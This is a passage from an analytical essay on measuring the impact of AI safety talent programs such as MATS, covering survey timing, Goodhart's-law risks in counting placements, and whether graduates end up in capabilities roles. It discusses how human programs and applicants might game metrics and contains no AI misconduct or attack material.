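Careers develop slowly, which explains some of this. Hobbhahn's route from *Superintelligence* to founding Apollo took about eight years, so no survey could have recorded that result much sooner. Kidd says a program's most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically appear 6–18 months after it ends. In the latest MATS data, at least 70% of respondents from each of the three oldest cohorts had published something since the program, compared with 40% and 33% in the two newest, whose alumni had had less time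 to publish.

The rest of the delay comes from how the team collects the data. The 2020 survey relied on advisers who knew the respondents fairly well, so it tended to miss people who had arrived too recently for the advisers to know them. The surveys were also three years apart. If career changes happen at a steady rate, an average of 18 months passes between a change and the next survey. An annual survey would cut that to six months.

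This matters more if careers now move quickly. When asked whether short AI timelines weaken the case for her work, Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. She thought short timelines somewhat weakened the case for programs aimed at high-school students. In one MATS cohort that stayed on for extra research time, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, though they had already completed the main program.

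Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs research mentoring, once estimated that the participants it considers most promising took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. These participants are roughly the top tenth in its mentoring program, so this is not a typical time. Kairos has also just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving and has an obvious interest in the answer. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the time between surveys is now longer than the time these participants take to have an impact.

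Kairos also used a faster method, in which an AI agent searched for past participants who now had full-time safety roles and staff checked each result by hand. They found about 80. A funder could repeat such a search every few months, but it would only show where people had gone to work. Kairos concedes that it is harder to be sure what caused the moves.

### Will newcomers still be useful?

A more basic worry is that past careers may be a poor guide to future ones, however quickly anyone measures them. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that about half of the coming year's serious newcomers to AI safety would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. That reader would already give less priority to programs for beginners. On this view, the 2023 survey could be accurate about what university groups achieved in 2021 but a poor guide to what they can achieve now.

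Another commenter replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk. New researchers can also use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The first reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but thought that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

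The argument seems strongest against long research training for complete beginners, and much weaker against recruiting an experienced lawyer or manager. Short timelines could also make a program that only brings people in sooner far more valuable than it once was, if the next two years matter most. Six months is 5% of a ten-year career but a quarter of those two years.

Coefficient Giving is meanwhile making decisions much faster. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports committing $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The funder has shortened its investigations and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A survey every three years is too slow to guide decisions made at this pace. A comparison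 of past applicants might produce results sooner, since Thomas-Walters proposes following applicants for 18 months, and that much time has already passed for people who applied to programs in 2024.

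## Could rewarding placements lead programs and funders astray?

A count of graduates in priority roles is much quicker to produce than a three-hour survey, so a funder that approves grants within days might come to rely on the count. Suppose it must choose between two programs that each admit ten people. All ten of program A's participants reach a priority role, but nine would have done so anyway. Five of program B's participants reach one, and only one of the ten would have done so anyway.

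| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 10 | 10 |
| Reached a priority role | 10 | 5 |
| Would have reached one anyway | 9 | 1 |
| Extra people in priority roles | 1 | 4 |

Program A makes ten placements and program B makes five, but B adds four people who would not otherwise have entered these roles, while A adds one. If the funder pays $20,000 per placement, each additional person costs it $200,000 at A and $25,000 at B.

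B's staff can respond by admitting the kind of people A admits. The two programs then each place ten. The combined count rises from 15 to 20 and the number of extra people falls from five to two, even though every reported placement is real. The example is a little unfair to A because it assigns no value to getting nine people into their roles sooner, but the count wouldn't show whether A had done that.

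### Four ways for the measure to fail

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as what happens when optimizing a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. The paper describes four types, and placements are vulnerable to all of them.

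Regressional Goodhart needs only noise. In the simplest model, the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus a random error, so choosing the programs with the highest *M* also means choosing the luckiest ones. If *G* and the error are independent and normally distributed, then:

expected lead in *G* = observed lead in *M* × var(*G*) ÷ (var(*G*) + var(error))

If measurement error varies as much as true quality does, a program that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. The errors here could be large. Only six of the 329 respondents in 2023 listed MATS, so three more mentions would have raised its total by half. Picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random, but the funder should expect that program to be worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any imperfect measure.

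Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The surveys mostly cover years when the field was small and a typical cohort had a few dozen people at most. A program that trains a thousand people a year may run short of good mentors, and its graduates may run short of good jobs, so the thousandth placement could be worth far less than the tenth.

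In causal Goodhart, the funder's own actions break the link between placements and training quality. Coefficient Giving funds both training programs and AI safety organizations that hire their graduates. If it gives the employers more money, they hire more people, and placement figures rise at every program even if none of them teaches better. The funder could then credit better training for a rise that its own grants partly caused.

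Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. B's switch to safer applicants is a mild version of this. A program could also stretch its definition of a safety job, or press its happiest alumni to answer the survey. It could hire its own graduates to run the next cohort, and they would count because the 2020 survey treated community building as priority work.

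Applicants can game a program too, and the defenses against this have a drawback. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd argues that safety programs should pay less than technology internships, because accepting lower pay is a sign that someone cares about the work. MATS cut its stipend in two steps from $50 an hour to $30, the second time after finding that 85% of alumni would accept $30. Lower pay is a sensible way to deter people who mainly want a line on their résumé. But someone who will take a pay cut to work on AI safety is also more likely to have entered the field without MATS, so lower pay may make MATS more like program A.

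### Has this happened?

In 2022, Zabel, who was running the team, warned that her area was "rife with opportunities to fall prey to measurability bias", meaning a preference for grants that come with impressive numbers or credentials. She worried that the team might fund very large numbers of people, very popular content or prestigious names, partly because others would reward it socially. This could leave less support for what seemed most promising to her on reflection, which tended to be targeted help for exceptionally promising people. She added that any of these projects could turn out to be very valuable.

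Zabel expected the problem to grow as she hired more people, since she would have to rely more on trust and metrics and less on her own view of each project. The team had four members then and has 11 now. She was mostly predicting a distortion, but she regretted not pushing harder for some promising opportunities that were difficult to evaluate, which comes close to being an example. She also thought she had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long.

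Miranda Zhang, who commented on Zabel's post, shared the concern and extended it to reputation. In a small community, she wrote, relying on a known name takes less effort than investigating a stranger. Her worry was about grantmaking in general, and she didn't name a grant that had gone wrong because of it.

Oliver Habryka has made the most pointed Goodhart's law criticism from outside the team, though he applied it to MATS's admissions rather than the funder's surveys. Habryka runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, which 15 respondents listed as a top influence in 2023. In a 2025 exchange with Kidd, he said the typical MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts and that applicants were optimizing against MATS's selection process. Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while coding scores and mentors' ratings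 had risen. Habryka answered that you'd expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

He is right that the acceptance rate can't settle this. The ratings are better evidence, but Habryka suspected they had risen because more of the mentors now wanted mainly machine-learning skill. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the early cohort also had more very weak participants. A decline could also have an innocent explanation, since the first cohorts may have already taken the people who had cared about AI safety for years.

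Another mentor in that discussion said that even when mentors want participants to think carefully, the participants' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show to others. He had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the program just thinking. His account is evidence that career incentives shape what people do in such programs, but those incentives would exist even if the funder had never run a survey.

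The Goodhart objection to Open Philanthropy rests mainly on Zabel's own warning and on general argument. There is no public case of a program changing its admissions to do well in the surveys, or of a worse program winning a grant because of its score. Open Philanthropy declined to fund AI Safety Camp despite Arb's low estimate of its cost per new researcher, but nobody outside the capacity-building team can tell whether any measure of impact affected that decision. Rose, who led the team by then, has said only that the camp leadership's involvement in protests was not a factor.

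### When the job itself may do harm

Even a perfect estimate of how many extra people a program put into roles would be misleading if some of those roles make things worse. OpenAI's high weighted scores in the 2020 survey, which were due in large part to its own employees, show how hard it is to tell from the results whether roles are harmful.

Those scores are somewhat circular, because advisers probably gave some of these people high weights partly for working at OpenAI, and OpenAI then got credit for making their careers valuable. If the advisers overrated such jobs, that error raised the scores of OpenAI and of every course, book or group that had helped someone get one. A respondent with a weight of 100 who says a program "helped a lot" gives it 1,000 weighted points, whether the career turns out well or badly. The negative ratings don't fix this, since respondents used them for things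 that had held them back.

The survey also took place before a group of employees left OpenAI and formed Anthropic. Rose thought some of the credit might belong to individuals or small teams inside OpenAI rather than the company, so a high score was not a clear endorsement of the company's work.

People in the field still disagree about whether such jobs are good. When *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* came out in 2026, one commenter asked how much these programs bring the dangers closer by feeding people into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Habryka answered a related charge, about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, by insisting that the benefits be counted just as broadly.

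Still, Habryka found it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that capacity building has been net negative. His main complaint was that some of it undermines what the rest has achieved. He would ask whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By that test, one program could do good and another harm, even if both placed the same number of people.

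Bergal agreed with Habryka that harms should be counted as well as benefits, but thought the world would be worse off without the wider movement. She doubted that slower AI development would have given people much time for useful preparation, because they would have faced the risks "more blindly". She also argued that these programs can do little to speed up AI now that so much money and interest flows into it for other reasons.

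Her last point is persuasive about an ordinary engineer who joins a large AI company today, but less so about the rare person who starts a new one. The original charge was about a few such founders. She does count the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, among the movement's substantial negatives. Seven respondents in 2023 still listed FTX's philanthropic arm among their top influences.

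### What the job ratios show

One commenter defended MATS with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This defense works only if the ratio is what matters. If each new capabilities researcher does more harm than each new safety researcher does good, the additions leave the world worse off despite the better ratio.

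A commenter, possibly Kidd, cited long-term career data showing eight MATS alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The commenter wrote of "our alumni", so they presumably work at MATS. They guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 typical capabilities researchers, though they didn't think ten was crazy.

With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the placements would be harmful overall only if the average capabilities hire did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety hire does good. That seems unlikely for typical hires, but one extremely consequential person could change the average. The comparison also depends on the safety jobs being helpful. Another commenter disputed that they are, arguing that making today's models more reliable could mostly speed up capabilities if the methods fail on much more powerful systems.

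The ratio also depends on who does the classifying. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of 72 respondents reported working on capabilities. MATS first published this as 7%, and Kidd later corrected it to 1%, explaining that the higher figure had wrongly included people from outside the reporting period. From that survey, a commenter calculated that about three alumni worked in capabilities for every 100 employed in safety, whereas the 8:1 ratio implies 12 or 13.

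Some alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, and those who went into capabilities may have been less willing to answer a safety program's survey. The results also depend on how the work is labeled. Kidd notes that alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and some also ticked capabilities. Someone who thinks those teams mainly help their employers build stronger models would count the same people differently.

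### Safeguards and what they cost

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses ways to make a measure harder to game, including keeping it secret, randomizing it, combining several measures, and choosing the measure after the fact. The 2020 survey had some protection of the last kind, because a program that ran in 2017 couldn't have tailored its work to questions that didn't exist yet. A future survey would have less, because the questions, scoring rules and selection criteria are now public.

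Program A could do well on all four of the 2020 survey's measures, since its graduates are successful and probably grateful. Human judgment helps more here, as long as grantmakers keep asking how many of A's participants already had job offers. Manheim cites research on "surrogation", in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and start treating it as the goal. He also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could cheat a measure before adopting it. For placements, that exercise would quickly show that programs could cheat by hiring their own graduates.

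Open Philanthropy published only the top ten influences on each of its main measures because the team feared that a low rank would make an organization look worse than the evidence justified. Scores depended heavily on whom the team had surveyed and when each program had been most active. Rose also mentions respondents' privacy as a reason for leaving out some results. These are good reasons, particularly when a few answers could change a rank. Preventing gaming was not the aim, and hiding the ranks does little to prevent it, because every program can see that the funder wants people in priority roles. Hiding the respondent weights probably does more, since programs can only guess whose answers count most.

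However, Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the sense that a measure is fair. A low-ranked program can't tell whether it taught badly, peaked in the wrong years or lost credit when staff interpreted an ambiguous answer, so it can neither learn from the result nor contest it. Secrecy also affects programs unevenly. Leaders of 80,000 Hours, CEA, MIRI, CFAR and FHI gave feedback on the survey's design, and 80,000 Hours and CFAR borrowed the questionnaire for their own evaluations, while smaller programs had no such access.

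MATS faced a similar choice over the anonymous advisers who help it pick mentors. Kidd said that anonymity makes their ratings more honest. Habryka accepted that this was a messy trade-off, but said the summary statistics MATS had published gave him little to check, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named. Open Philanthropy could offer the same choice to the people who set its respondent weights. It could also tell each program privately how many respondents mentioned it and how staff coded their answers, so that the program could correct errors without a public ranking. The team did invite people to get in touch if the unpublished results would help their work, but it didn't promise to share them, and a program would only think to ask if it already suspected a problem.
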